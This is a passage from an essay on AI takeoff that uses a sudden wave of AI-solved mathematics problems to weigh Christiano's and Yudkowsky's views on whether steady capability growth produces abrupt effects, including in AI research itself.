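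A steady rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in results when many problems are about equally hard for a machine. Suppose 30 famous problems each required a score between 160 and 170 on some scale, and AI gained 14 points a year. It would solve none for years and then all 30 within about nine months. Mathematicians working at a roughly constant level would have solved one now and then. On this account, the jump happened when AI reached the level the problems required, much as a Go program whose Elo rose steadily would suddenly start beating professionals.

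This supports part of Christiano's argument. He has said that he predicts continuous growth in AI performance, but not that risks will emerge gradually. Observers also had some warning about a year before the wave of solutions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to the olympiad results of July 2025, when mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too error-prone began to try it.

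But the same account helps Yudkowsky more, because he cares mainly about effects, and those on mathematics were abrupt. djbinder calls the experience of Go professionals after AlphaGo perhaps the closest comparison, but considers the change in mathematics more serious. Go players can still compete with each other however strong the programs are, whereas a theorem stays proved once somebody has proved it.

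Christiano's best remaining reply is that mathematics, like Go, has little direct economic importance. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist impressed by the October results, knew of no direct practical use for any of them. The change has been less dramatic where more is at stake. METR finds that the discovery of software vulnerabilities has also sped up, but generally less for the more severe ones. Databases of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited are growing much more slowly than databases of all known vulnerabilities.

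Mathematics also resembles Go in that a computer can check the result, provided the proof is written in a formal language. This makes it an unusually easy field for AI to enter. Most work can't be checked this way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the index. The index is evidently a poor measure of how ready a model is for a particular job.

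AI research itself is the field that matters most for takeoff. Steady progress there could still lead to a jump if many of its open problems become solvable at about the same time, as happened in mathematics. Solutions to those problems would also make the next AI better, unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Experiments in AI research cost money and take time, which may spread out the gains. But having many people already working in the field would not be enough to prevent a jump, since the most crowded part of mathematics had one.
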